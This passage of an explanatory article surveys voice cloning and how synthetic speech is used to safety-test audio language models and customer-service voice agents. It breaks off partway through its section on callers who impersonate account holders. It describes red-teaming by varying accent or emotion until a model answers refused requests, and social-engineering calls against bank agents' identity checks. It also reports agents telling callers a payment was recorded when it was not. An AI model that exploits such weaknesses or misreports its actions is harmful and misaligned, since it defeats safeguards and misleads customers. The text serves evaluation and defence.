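# Synthetic voices in adversarial testing and in attacks

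## How machines produce and copy voices

Speech synthesis is the production of spoken language by a machine. A synthetic voice may read out directions in a car, answer a company's telephone, or speak for someone who can no longer speak. Most synthetic voices come from text-to-speech, software that turns written text into spoken audio. Older systems usually had one voice each, and listeners could easily tell that it came from a machine. Current systems can speak in many voices and can imitate a particular person from recordings of that person, which is called voice cloning.

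Early speech synthesis systems cut up a speaker's recordings and joined the fragments into new sentences, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026). The results were intelligible, but the joins were often audible, and every new voice needed a new database of recordings. Statistical models, which improved greatly in the 1990s, gave smoother speech that sounded flat. Neural networks took over after 2016, when Google's WaveNet showed that a network could generate a convincing sound wave directly.

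### From text to sound

The survey *Voice Cloning* (2025) divides a text-to-speech system into three parts. First, text analysis determines what to pronounce, turning "16" into "sixteen" and letters into speech sounds. An acoustic model then predicts how the sentence should sound from moment to moment, including its intonation, timing and timbre. Finally, a vocoder turns that prediction into a waveform, the series of numbers that a loudspeaker plays.

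The middle step exists because waveforms are unwieldy. Tacotron 2, the Google system introduced in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017), produces 24,000 values for each second of sound. Its acoustic model predicts a mel spectrogram, a much smaller grid of time and frequency in which each cell holds the strength of the sound at that moment and frequency. Tacotron 2 uses 80 frequency bands and 80 time steps per second, which makes 6,400 values per second. The bands are narrow at low frequencies, which carry most of what makes speech intelligible, and wide at high frequencies, where hissing consonants need less detail. The grid leaves out some information about the original wave, so the vocoder has to supply a plausible substitute.

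Listeners rated the naturalness of Tacotron 2's speech at 4.53 on a five-point scale, against 4.58 for professional recordings. But raters who heard the two side by side slightly preferred the human, and Shen and colleagues judged that 23 sentences in a separate set of 100 had unnatural stress or melody. Still, by the end of 2017 a machine could read a sentence aloud almost as well as a professional, though only in the one voice it had learned.

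Many later systems replace the grid with audio tokens, which are entries in a learned inventory of very short stretches of sound. A language model can then predict the next token of speech much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. However, *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (Guan, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that goes back to mel spectrograms. Its language model generates a coarse version of the grid, further networks fill in the detail, and a separate vocoder makes the sound.

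### One system, many voices

A system that can speak in more than one voice needs a way to specify which one to use. The speaker embedding made cloning practical by specifying the voice as a list of numbers that describes how a person sounds, regardless of what they are saying.

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, copied voices using two networks. They trained the first on recordings of 18,000 people to tell whether two recordings came from the same speaker. It reduced each recording to a list of 256 numbers, placing recordings of one person close together and recordings of different people far apart. They then trained the second network to produce speech from a text and one of these lists. Given about five seconds of speech from a stranger, the first network computed the list and the second spoke any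 text in a voice resembling the stranger's, without further training of either network.

The 2018 system's imitations resembled real speakers only approximately. On a five-point scale of similarity to the real speaker, raters gave an average of 3.28 to imitations of people who were not in the training data, 4.22 to imitations of people who were, and 4.67 to pairs of genuine recordings of one person. The system reproduced gender and pitch well but lost some of each speaker's habits of rhythm and melody. The team named impersonation without consent as a possible misuse, and offered the reassurance that the synthetic voices were easy to distinguish from real ones.

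In the same experiment, Jia and colleagues fed the system a random list of numbers instead of one computed from a recording, and it spoke in a new voice that belonged to nobody. Such a list, called a speaker embedding, is a position in a space of possible voices, and a user can pick a real person's position or one that matches no real person.

### Four ways to obtain a voice

In the simplest arrangement, the maker of a text-to-speech system supplies stock voices, and the user chooses one and types the text to be spoken. The user cannot make such a system imitate a person of their choice.

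Voice conversion software takes one person's speech and makes it sound like another speaker while keeping the words, so part of the performance comes from a living person. According to Sun and colleagues, conversion carries over the colour of the target's voice and its average melody, but does not reliably reproduce the target's accent.

Cloning by training further trains an existing speech model on recordings of one person, producing a separate version of the model for that person. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, did this for 50 Mandarin speakers, with 20 minutes of speech from each. Each new target requires another round of training, which takes from minutes to a couple of hours with current models.

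Cloning from a short sample skips that work. A single general model takes a brief recording and a text, and generates speech of the text in the recorded voice. Cloning the next target's voice requires only another recording. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning because the model is not trained on the voice it imitates.

Text-to-speech, voice conversion and voice cloning overlap. Hong and colleagues trained two text-to-speech systems and one voice conversion system on the same speakers, and all three imitated those speakers. The difference between the techniques hardly matters to the person being imitated. Converting speech into a particular person's voice is also cloning in the ordinary sense, although surveys tend to treat conversion and cloning as separate techniques, and *Voice Cloning* uses "cloning" only for adapting text-to-speech to new speakers.

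### From hours of speech to seconds

Tacotron 2 learned its voice from 24.6 hours of recordings of one professional speaker. That much data was close to necessary with the methods of the time. *Speech Synthesis as Augmentation for Low-Resource ASR* (2020) reports that the same design produced good speech when trained on 24 hours of recordings, but that one hour produced only babble in a voice that strongly resembled the speaker's. Models that had already learned from many other speakers needed only minutes of recordings from a new one. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, January 2026) presents a model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio.

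Going from 24.6 hours to three seconds is a reduction by a factor of almost thirty thousand, but the total amount of speech in the process has grown enormously. The Qwen model first learned from over five million hours of recordings in ten languages, roughly 570 years of continuous talk. Because it learned to speak from those recordings of other people, a short sample can be enough to indicate which sort of voice to produce. Nearly anyone who has left a voicemail greeting has supplied three seconds, so targets have little say in whether their voices are copied.

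The 2018 system already needed only about five seconds of speech, and the change by 2026 lies mostly in quality. In tests by Guan and colleagues, speech recognition software got 1.66 per cent of the words wrong when it transcribed English sentences that the Qwen model had spoken in cloned voices, and 1.15 per cent for their own best model. Word accuracy does not measure likeness, and a few seconds cannot contain all of a person's habits of speech. Sun and colleagues note that sample-based cloning does worse with noisy recordings and with accents that are rare in the training data. Partly for this reason, the Qwen Team offers two methods. One computes a speaker embedding from the sample, and the other gives the model the sample with its transcript, which preserves more of the speaker's rhythm and melody.

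### How AI systems take in speech

A voice assistant can turn speech into input for a language model in two basic ways. A cascaded system transcribes the speech and passes the transcript to an ordinary text model. If the system answers aloud, it uses text-to-speech to read out the reply. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* that the transcript keeps only the words, so tone, accent and emotion never reach the model that composes the answer. An accent can still make the answer worse by causing transcription errors.

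An audio language model processes speech directly, without first transcribing it. Software converts the sound into audio tokens or other numerical representations, which go into the language model. These preserve at least some of the speaker's tone and accent, so two people can ask the same question in the same words and get different answers.

There is evidence that audio language models give less helpful replies to some voices than to others. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) took 40 questions, added a version of each with hesitations, and used voice cloning to produce them all in twelve voices covering six English accents and two genders. Three audio language models gave 2,880 replies. Another language model scored the replies for helpfulness from 1 to 5, without being given the voice that had prompted each one. Replies to the Eastern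 European woman's voice averaged 3.15, and replies to the Southern British woman's averaged 3.62. The replies were equally polite, but the weaker ones were vaguer and shorter.

Across all replies, accent had no statistically significant effect on these scores. The effect was significant when 18 human raters compared replies directly, ranking replies to Eastern European and Chinese accents below replies to American ones. The study used only one speaker for each combination of accent and gender, so any apparent effect of accent may come from the individual voice or from flaws in the cloning.

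Other work suggests that direct access to sound often changes a model's behaviour less than one would expect. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four audio language models with cascades, using a cascade built on the same text model for three of them. On tasks that require only the words, the closest pair behaved almost identically. When both systems put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent expected by chance. Another model differed considerably more from its cascade.

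Newer commercial systems show a related pattern even when the words alone are not enough to judge the situation. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four of these systems play an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call. A synthetic voice playing the caller wept while insisting that nothing was wrong. All four systems closed the call in all five runs, even though three of them reliably identified the distress when the researchers asked about it directly.

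These findings are more compatible than they first seem, because Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues measured small shifts in the quality of advice over thousands of replies, while Bartelds and colleagues measured yes-or-no decisions. A voice could easily affect the quality of advice without changing a yes-or-no decision. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight audio language models for stereotyped responses to women and elderly speakers. Much of the stereotyping remained when they replaced the recording with its transcript, so that part came from the underlying text model. Researchers therefore need to test the plain text as well before they attribute a difference to the voice.

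### Red teaming, variety and impersonation

Red teaming means authorised attempts to make a system fail so that its makers can find and fix the failures. The red team of a text chatbot writes requests that the chatbot should refuse and checks whether it does. With an audio language model, each request also needs a speaker, and the model may refuse a request from one speaker but accept it from another. Human recordings are poorly suited to testing this because their speakers differ in accent, mood and microphone all at once. Synthetic voices let a tester change one of these while keeping the others roughly constant.

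Speech synthesis can render one text in many voices. Aloufi and colleagues rendered each of 700 harmless and harmful prompts in 48 versions that differed in gender, accent and emotion, for a total of 33,600 recordings. Attackers can also vary the voice to find a manner of speaking in which a model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. Aloufi and colleagues list several earlier studies of attacks through speech, including one based on accents.

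The other use is impersonation, in which any text can be spoken in one particular person's voice. Hong and colleagues cloned the voices of their 50 speakers to test speaker verification, which automatically checks whether a voice belongs to the expected person. Criminals also impersonate people for gain. Sun and colleagues recount a 2019 case in which fraudsters imitated the voice of a parent company's head and got its British subsidiary to transfer money.

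Voice cloning can be used for either variety or impersonation, so its use alone does not show which is intended. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues cloned real people's voices only to get a range of accents, and the speakers' identities did not matter to the study. Variety requires voices that differ as real speakers' voices do, but nobody has to recognise them. An impersonation needs no such range, as long as it convinces the relative on the telephone or the software at the bank.

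## Turning written safety tests into spoken ones

Developers already have large collections of written safety tests for chatbots. To reuse them on models that take in speech, they convert each prompt into a recording with text-to-speech software and play it to the model.

The tester first chooses prompts, most of which are requests that a model ought to refuse, such as a request for help with a fraud. The set also needs harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A text-to-speech system, or synthesiser, may misread "Mr" or "16", so testers write these out as words. They usually leave out equations and computer code, which hardly anyone would read aloud to an assistant. The synthesiser turns each remaining prompt into an audio file, which the tester feeds to the model.

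Testers usually score answers as text, so software first transcribes any that the model speaks. A person or another language model then labels each answer as a refusal, a harmless answer or a harmful one. Finally, the tester gives the model the same prompts in writing. Since the wording is the same, a larger share of harmful answers to the recordings suggests that the model's safeguards work less well for speech.

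Other possible explanations are that the synthesiser mispronounced the request or that the model misunderstood a clear recording. Misunderstanding can also hide a problem, since a model that mistakes a question about weapons for one about gardening will look safe. A good test therefore has to distinguish safeguard failures from mispronunciation and misunderstanding.

### Origins in software testing

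Software engineers met this problem when they began to test speech recognisers, which transcribe speech, with synthetic voices. *CrossASR* (Asyrofi, Thung and colleagues, 2020) used text-to-speech to avoid recording people and transcribing the recordings by hand, with the written sentence serving as the correct transcript. Four synthesisers each read out the same 20,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament, and every recording went to four recognisers, which made 320,000 tests.

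Asyrofi and colleagues compared the four transcripts of each recording to tell the recognisers' mistakes from the synthesisers'. If at least one recogniser got every word right, they assumed the speech was intelligible and counted a failure against any recogniser that made a mistake. If all four were wrong, the synthesiser might have caused the errors, so they left the result undecided.

That precaution left 260,576 of the 320,000 results (81 per cent) undecided. The rest were 33,618 failures and 25,806 successes. With Espeak, one of the four synthesisers, 98 per cent of results were undecided. The researchers checked a sample of 395 failures with the help of a native English speaker and found that all but 12 were genuine. In one of those 12, the synthetic voice had apparently said "reduces" instead of "produces", and the recogniser had correctly transcribed what it said.

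The team also trained a classifier on earlier results to pick out sentences likely to cause further failures. In five hours of testing with Google's synthesiser, this raised the number of failures found from 666 to 1,567. Safety testers often concentrate on weak spots similarly, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often systems fail in ordinary use.

Even an intelligible synthetic recording can be an unfair test. In *Synthesizing Speech Test Cases with Text-to-Speech*, Lau, Tan and colleagues (2023) had four synthesisers read almost 22,000 sentences for which human recordings already existed. Between 13 and 34 per cent of the failures on synthetic speech, depending on the recogniser, were false alarms, meaning that the recogniser transcribed the human recording correctly and at least one other recogniser had also failed on the synthetic version. Google's synthesiser caused the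 fewest false alarms and Espeak the most.

This is consistent with the manual check of 2020, which only tested whether a person could make out the words. Lau and colleagues traced many of the false alarms to unclear synthetic speech, but also note that recognisers learn mainly from human recordings and may do badly on speech that differs from them. Today's synthesisers sound far more human than those four did, so false alarms are probably rarer now. Confirming this for a particular model still requires some human recordings.

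### The spoken tests of GPT-4o

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes how the company applied the same idea to safety. GPT-4o is an audio language model that can answer aloud. OpenAI took existing written tests, used its text-to-speech model Voice Engine to convert them to speech, and scored the text of GPT-4o's replies. It also developed some of its repeatable tests from the work of more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and tested the model by hand.

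In the safety tests, 95 per cent of GPT-4o's replies to written prompts were safe, compared with 93 per cent of its replies to spoken ones. The model refused harmless requests about equally often in both forms. OpenAI concluded that the refusals the model had learned for text carried over well to speech. That is fair, although by these rounded figures unsafe replies rose from about 5 per cent to about 7, an increase of about two-fifths.

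OpenAI also checked whether the speaker's voice affected GPT-4o's responses by repeating some tests in three of its own stock voices and in 27 voices sampled from speakers from many countries. The model's refusals did not vary from voice to voice. Its scores on knowledge and common-sense questions were slightly lower for the 27 voices, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI had trained the model on a diverse set of voices to make its behavior consistent across them.

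OpenAI acknowledged that the method has limits. The synthesiser may cause what looks like a mistake by the model, especially if the text contains symbols or depends on its layout. Synthetic prompts may also lack the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real use. Scoring only the text of a reply misses problems with its sound, such as an answer in an unauthorised voice, so OpenAI used separate software to check for that.

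OpenAI saw anecdotal signs that GPT-4o's safeguards weakened when the recording was poor, when it contained background noise or echoes, or when something interrupted the model while it was speaking. Clean synthetic prompts include none of these conditions, so the two-point gap between text and speech may well be larger for someone talking to the model in a noisy room.

### A closer comparison of speech and text

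Aloufi and colleagues made a more detailed comparison using two models, Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio. They used synthetic speech because no existing collection of real speech combined high-quality recordings, exact labels for harmful content and a balanced mix of speakers.

Their safety set contains 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories such as financial crime, self-harm and violations of privacy. A single synthetic voice, female and neutral in tone with an American accent, reads all of them, so a change of speaker cannot explain differences between categories.

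Another language model judged the replies. It first checked whether each reply showed that the tested model had understood the request, and Aloufi and colleagues discarded replies that did not. The judge then separated harmful answers from refusals and harmless answers. A dangerous answer counted as harmful even if it came with a warning.

Phi-4 refused 50 per cent of the spoken requests, answered 40 per cent harmlessly and gave harmful answers to 10 per cent. The corresponding figures for Qwen2-Audio were 46, 42 and 11 per cent. A model can refuse few requests and still give mostly harmless answers. Phi-4 refused only 10 per cent of the requests about controversial topics but answered 88 per cent of them harmlessly. The highest rates of harmful answers were 21 per cent for Qwen2-Audio on drug abuse and 19 per cent for Phi-4 on animal abuse.

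Both models were less safe when the requests were spoken. Aloufi and colleagues report a relative loss of safety of 22 per cent for Phi-4 and 31 per cent for Qwen2-Audio, but they define this measure only in words. It cannot refer to the share of safe answers, because Qwen2-Audio responded safely to 88 per cent of the spoken requests, and if that were 31 per cent below its result for text, the text result would be above 100 per cent. The measure may refer to refusals alone, or to the increase in harmful answers. The figures therefore show the direction of the difference, but comparing them with OpenAI's two percentage points would not be useful.

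The judge's labels are another source of uncertainty. One of the researchers labelled 150 replies by hand, without seeing the judge's labels, and agreed with the judge 85 per cent of the time. That average includes easier questions, such as whether the model had understood the request. On the safety label, they agreed on only 68 per cent of 50 replies. Some of the disagreements may have been about whether a reply was a refusal or merely harmless, which would not affect the share of harmful answers. But when only one answer in ten is harmful, a few wrong labels can change that share considerably.

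Aloufi and colleagues attribute the difference between the models partly to how each one feeds sound into its language model. Two models are too few to establish this, since they also differ in their training. The safety set also has only one synthetic voice and no human recordings, so some of the gap between speech and text could be due to that voice or to synthetic speech in general.

### What 33,600 recordings can show

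Aloufi and colleagues tested whether the voice matters using their separate fairness set, which has 700 prompts in 48 versions each. Half of the prompts are harmless, and the other half are harmful requests, 50 from each of seven categories.

Synthesis makes it easy to produce many versions of a spoken test. If each of the 33,600 recordings lasts six seconds, the full set runs for 56 hours. A person would have to read for 70 minutes without a pause to record just one version, and the full set would require speakers with six different accents who could sound sad, happy or angry. Two models answering every recording produce 67,200 replies, so testers rely on automatic judges despite their errors.

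A test with this many recordings can look more precise than it is. The 33,600 recordings contain only 700 different requests, each in 48 versions, and adding another voice would not add any new requests. Any kind of harm missing from the original prompts is also missing from the recordings.

Phi-4 and Qwen2-Audio both answered harmless prompts in a neutral, professional tone, whatever the accent. With harmful requests, the safety of the replies varied by accent. It differed most between African accents and English or American ones for Phi-4, and between Indian accents and American or Australian ones for Qwen2-Audio. Sad voices also got different results from angry or happy ones. Aloufi and colleagues report the size of these disparities, but not which accents received the more harmful answers.

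These results differ from those for GPT-4o, whose refusals were consistent across voices. OpenAI's training on diverse voices may explain the difference, but the two tests also used different prompts and measures. In another experiment, Aloufi and colleagues added small, deliberately disruptive changes to the recordings. These made Qwen2-Audio's replies slower and shorter but changed their meaning only slightly.

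Aloufi and colleagues write that earlier studies uniformly found that models behave differently when a request is spoken. Their overview gives this claim only limited support, because just two of the eight works in it tested both speech and text. GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Qwen2-Audio all gave less safe answers to speech than to text, so the direction of the effect looks fairly consistent. The size of the gap is much less certain, and all three models are now old.

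### Risks that a transcript leaves out

Reading written prompts aloud tests only for dangers that are in the words. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, argue that this misses much of what can go wrong with audio. A transcript does not capture a scream or a gunshot. A false statement about an election becomes more dangerous in a politician's cloned voice, and some content is worse in a child's voice than in an adult's.

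Kang and colleagues used synthetic speech to build a safety benchmark. They derived its risk categories from the published rules of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. They then cloned the voices of public figures, produced speech in children's voices, and collected sound effects for dangers that involve no words. To check for excessive caution, they added harmless recordings that could easily be mistaken for harmful ones, such as news reports and safety training.

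The English part of the benchmark has 13,535 items. The part on spoken content uses 4,275 harmful and 4,275 harmless items. The team also translated 1,350 items into each of 16 other languages and synthesised the translations, which added 21,600 recordings. Three people reviewed the material, and the team kept only the items on which all three agreed.

The team also developed a filter, AudioGuard, that can check recordings entering or leaving an AI system. One component analyses the sound for the voice of a child or known public figure, or for a dangerous noise. Another transcribes the speech and classifies the text. Rules then combine the two results, so a company could, for example, treat misinformation differently when it is spoken in a public figure's voice.

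Kang and colleagues also used synthetic speech to train the filter. They converted written training texts to speech and then transcribed it, which introduced the kind of errors that the text classifier would have to handle in use. This raised the classifier's accuracy on the benchmark's spoken items from 90.2 to 93.6 per cent.

AudioGuard averaged 87.1 per cent accuracy across seven test sets. Kang and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio to do the same job, and they averaged 74.0 and 67.2 per cent respectively. AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per recording and Gemini 3 took 3.2, though Gemini's time includes sending data over the internet. The difference in accuracy was largest on the spoken items of the team's own benchmark, where AudioGuard scored 83.2 per cent, Gemini 3 35.7 and GPT-Audio 28.9.

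Those low scores are a poor measure of how well general models recognise harmful speech. A result counted as correct only if the system judged both the content and the voice correctly, and the general models were told to name any celebrity whose voice they recognised. On content alone, Gemini 3 scored 93.4 per cent, almost the same as AudioGuard's text classifier. Some of the failures may result from privacy training. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and if GPT-Audio had similar training, this benchmark would have counted its refusals as errors.

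One of AudioGuard's own results must also be wrong. On a set of recordings from the voice generator ElevenLabs, Kang and colleagues report its accuracy as 89.0 per cent for voice and content together but only 79.0 per cent for the voice alone. The first figure cannot be higher than the second, because getting both right includes getting the voice right. If the lower figure is correct, AudioGuard's overall average is at most 85.7 per cent, still well ahead of Gemini 3's.

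Results on four earlier benchmarks, three of them from other teams, are a better guide to how the filter would perform elsewhere. On these benchmarks, the filter beat the best general model by one to six percentage points. Some of them include material from automated attack frameworks, which search for recordings that get past a model's safeguards.

### Synthetic prompts and real users

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI tested them with synthetic speech and with recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations. It generated the text of the synthetic prompts from its safety rules to target rare and difficult cases. The company's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1.

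The table gives the safety scores of the larger model, GPT-Live-1, and of the older model that it replaced. A perfect score is 1.

| Topic | Users' recordings, older model | Users' recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
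| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

On the synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 did better in every category. On users' recordings, it improved greatly on illicit behaviour and somewhat on self-harm, but hardly at all on three other topics. Its score on emotional reliance, which concerns users who become too attached to the model, fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The fall was not statistically significant, but a tester who had only the synthetic prompts would have reported a clear improvement. OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use.

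The two sets contain different requests as well as different voices, so the voices may not be the reason for the difference. OpenAI notes that users' recordings tend to involve more ambiguous situations. To isolate the effect of synthetic speech, testers would need recordings of the same prompts spoken by real people and by a synthesiser.

Both sets probably overstate how much the new models improved on the older ones. OpenAI built the tests around situations that the older models handled badly, or that it expected them to. A new model that was no better overall would still tend to score higher on these cases, because some of its mistakes would occur in other situations. Because OpenAI chose the cases this way, the scores also do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

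OpenAI published no results for written versions of the same prompts, and none by accent. Its card for GPT-4o, a model two years older, is more informative on both points. The GPT-Live tests, though, are more informative about how people talk to voice models. OpenAI says users' recordings often include longer exchanges and persistent attempts to steer the model towards an unsafe answer. A test that plays one prompt at a time cannot reproduce these, because the synthetic speaker never responds to the model's answers.

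## Simulated callers that test voice agents in conversation

A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and can take actions such as rebooking a flight or changing a billing record. A recorded prompt can test how it answers one question, but most of the agent's work comes later in the call, when it has to ask for missing details, recover from a misheard name and make the right change in the company's records. To test this, developers use a simulated caller, a language model that plays a customer using a synthetic voice.

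A simulated caller has a goal and responds to what the agent says, unlike a recorded prompt, so it can spell its surname on request or object to a wrong amount. It can also interrupt, and testers can give it an accent and add busy street noise. Fraudsters could use the same technology on people, but in these tests the customers are fictional and software answers the phone.

### One test call

For each call, *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) gives the caller a personality and a private goal, such as moving to a flight that leaves before 10 pm and costs less than a set amount. It also fills a database with fictional bookings. A second copy of the database shows how the records should look after a perfect call.

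A decision tree fixes the caller's choices in advance. For example, the caller might accept an earlier flight if it costs less than $200 extra and decline it otherwise. Without such rules, the caller could reasonably pick either flight, so the testers would have no single correct result to check against.

The agent answers the call without any of this information. It asks for a name and a confirmation code, the caller's language model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software converts it to speech. The agent then looks up the booking with tools, which are commands that read or change the database. The agent offers a flight, the caller responds according to the decision tree, and the agent changes the booking. The caller says goodbye and hangs up.

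Finally, a program compares the database with the correct copy. The agent fails if any change is missing, wrong or unnecessary. An agent can reach the correct result but make mistakes along the way, so one language model reads the conversation for violations of company rules and another listens for misspoken codes and amounts.

Simulated callers can only hear what the agent says, so asking them whether a call went well is a simple but unreliable test. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,072 calls in which the simulated caller considered its goal met. In 1,122 of them (54 per cent), the agent had failed at least one requirement. For example, it might have told the caller that it had recorded a payment when it hadn't recorded the right amount.

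Interruptions are harder to simulate, because a capable language model may need more than a second to decide what to say. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) handles this by dividing the call into steps of a fifth of a second and pausing the simulated call while the caller's model works. In each step both sides send and receive audio, so they can talk at the same time. Every two seconds while the agent is speaking, one language model decides whether the caller should interrupt, and another decides whether it should murmur something like "mm-hmm".

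### How often voice agents succeed

Ray and colleagues tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The tasks came from an existing test for text agents, which let them compare speech with writing. Agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31, 49 and 51 per cent of the tasks with clear American voices and no interruptions. The figures fell to 26, 35 and 38 per cent with varied accents, background noise and interruptions. GPT-5 completed 85 per cent of the tasks in writing.

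Speech probably lowers performance less than that comparison suggests. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, which a voice agent cannot do without leaving the caller in silence. GPT-4.1, a text model that does not reason first, completed 54 per cent, only three points more than the best voice agent in clean conditions. Much of the gap between 51 and 85 per cent may therefore come from the need to answer quickly.

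Bogavelli and colleagues found a similar conflict between accuracy and speed when they ran 213 scenarios on 12 systems, five times each. Their most accurate system was a cascade in which GPT-5.4 worked from a transcript of the caller's speech. It passed the accuracy checks on 50 per cent of calls but met the standard for a good conversation on fewer than 1 per cent, mainly because it was slow, taking more than five seconds on average to reply when it had to use a tool. No system passed more than half of its calls on both measures.

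The repeated calls also showed that the result of a single attempt depends heavily on luck. The same cascade passed the accuracy checks at least once in five attempts in 81 per cent of scenarios, but its estimated chance of passing all five was only 22 per cent. A company that tried each scenario once could easily misjudge what its agent can handle.

Meyer and colleagues tested newer agents in September 2026. Their benchmark, VAmoS Energy, has 100 tasks in which a customer calls an electricity company with two to four requests. They ran each task three times on 14 agents, making 4,200 calls. The best agent, xAI's Grok Voice, completed 45 per cent of the calls that counted, and the worst completed 17 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-Live 1 completed 39 per cent. Agents did best on calls with two requests (56 per cent) and worst on calls with four (24 per cent). After a caller confirmed an action and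 raised the next request, agents sometimes forgot the confirmed action.

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,825 conversations totalling 387 hours. Five of its six settings are customer-service lines, such as a bank's or an insurer's. In the sixth, the agent has a map and must guide a pedestrian through a city by telephone. The average success rate across the six settings ranged from 1 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic to 49 per cent for an earlier version of Grok Voice.

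The setting affected success rates about as much as the agent did. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 succeeded in 20 per cent of Bhosale and colleagues' banking calls and 67 per cent of their travel calls. Comparing success rates from different benchmarks therefore cannot show whether agents are improving. The energy tasks would be especially misleading, because Meyer and colleagues deliberately selected combinations of requests that were difficult for an earlier agent.

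Some of the testers also have a commercial interest in the results. The energy benchmark's eight authors all work for Veris AI, which developed the simulation platform they used, so the company benefits if its tests persuade others that voice agents need this kind of evaluation. *τ-Voice* has four authors, three of whom work for Sierra, which builds customer-service agents, and *EVA-Bench* was written by employees of the software company ServiceNow. The ServiceNow and Sierra teams have released their benchmarks as open source, and the Veris team has published the code for its agents, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

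### Accent, noise and interruption

Ray and colleagues repeated their 114 shop tasks with only one kind of difficulty at a time, because a test that adds every difficulty at once cannot show which ones cause the failures. The table gives the percentage of tasks each company's agent completed.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Noise only | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
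| Accents only | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Interruptions only | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All together | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

Accents hurt performance the most on average, but hardly hurt Google's agent. The interruptions, which include coughs and remarks to other people in the room, hurt Google's and OpenAI's agents more than accents did. The apparent four-point improvement in xAI's agent under interruption is probably due to chance, since it amounts to about five of the 114 tasks.

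Bogavelli and colleagues tested a French accent, coffee-shop noise, and the two together on 90 of their scenarios. The accent and the noise each reduced the cascades' task completion by about 10 points, and together they reduced it by 19. Three systems that take in and produce speech directly were less affected. The accent did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of them, and their average task completion fell by no more than five points, even with the accent and noise combined.

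One explanation is transcription errors, which leave a cascade's language model with the wrong name or confirmation code. Across the seven cascades, accuracy in transcribing names, codes and similar details correlated closely with task completion (0.93, where 1 is perfect).

However, both teams tested OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 and got different results. Ray and colleagues found that its completion rate on the shop tasks was 11 points lower with accented callers, while Bogavelli and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy with the French accent. The tasks and accents were different, and neither team changed the accent alone. Ray and colleagues switched to different personas, each with its own voice and speaking style, and they describe their accent results as indicative. Bogavelli and colleagues used different voices for the French accent because their supplier did not reliably offer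 one voice in several accents. The individual voices may therefore explain part of the difference in results.

The effect of background noise depends heavily on its type. Meyer and colleagues mixed each background into the caller's audio at the same average strength. Agents completed 38.7 per cent of calls without background sound and 41.4 per cent with street noise, but 27.4 per cent with café chatter and 8.6 per cent with a television playing a technology news programme. Nine of the 14 agents completed less than 5 per cent of the calls with television.

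The agents mistook the broadcast for the caller's speech and either answered it or broke off their own replies. Loudness cannot explain the collapse, since the street noise did no measurable harm. Some of this may be easy to fix by changing settings, because the Veris team ran OpenAI's Realtime agents without noise reduction and switched it off for another product, Vapi.

Bogavelli and colleagues' caller does not systematically interrupt, so the shop tasks are the best evidence on interruptions. The average loss on those tasks was seven points, but three agents on one set of tasks are a weak basis for a general estimate.

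### Callers who lie about who they are

A simulated caller can also pretend to be someone else. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) included such callers in *VAmoS Bench*, an earlier Veris AI benchmark with 100 scenarios for a fictional bank's card service. They tested 11 agents three times on each scenario. Before revealing or changing anything, the agent had to obtain the last four digits of a card, a name, and an address or telephone number that matched the bank's records.

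The agents were good at refusing direct attempts to get around this check. They handled all 33 calls correctly when the caller invoked a branch manager, 32 of 33 when a supposed bank employee pressured them, and 29 of 33 when the caller claimed to have already passed the check.

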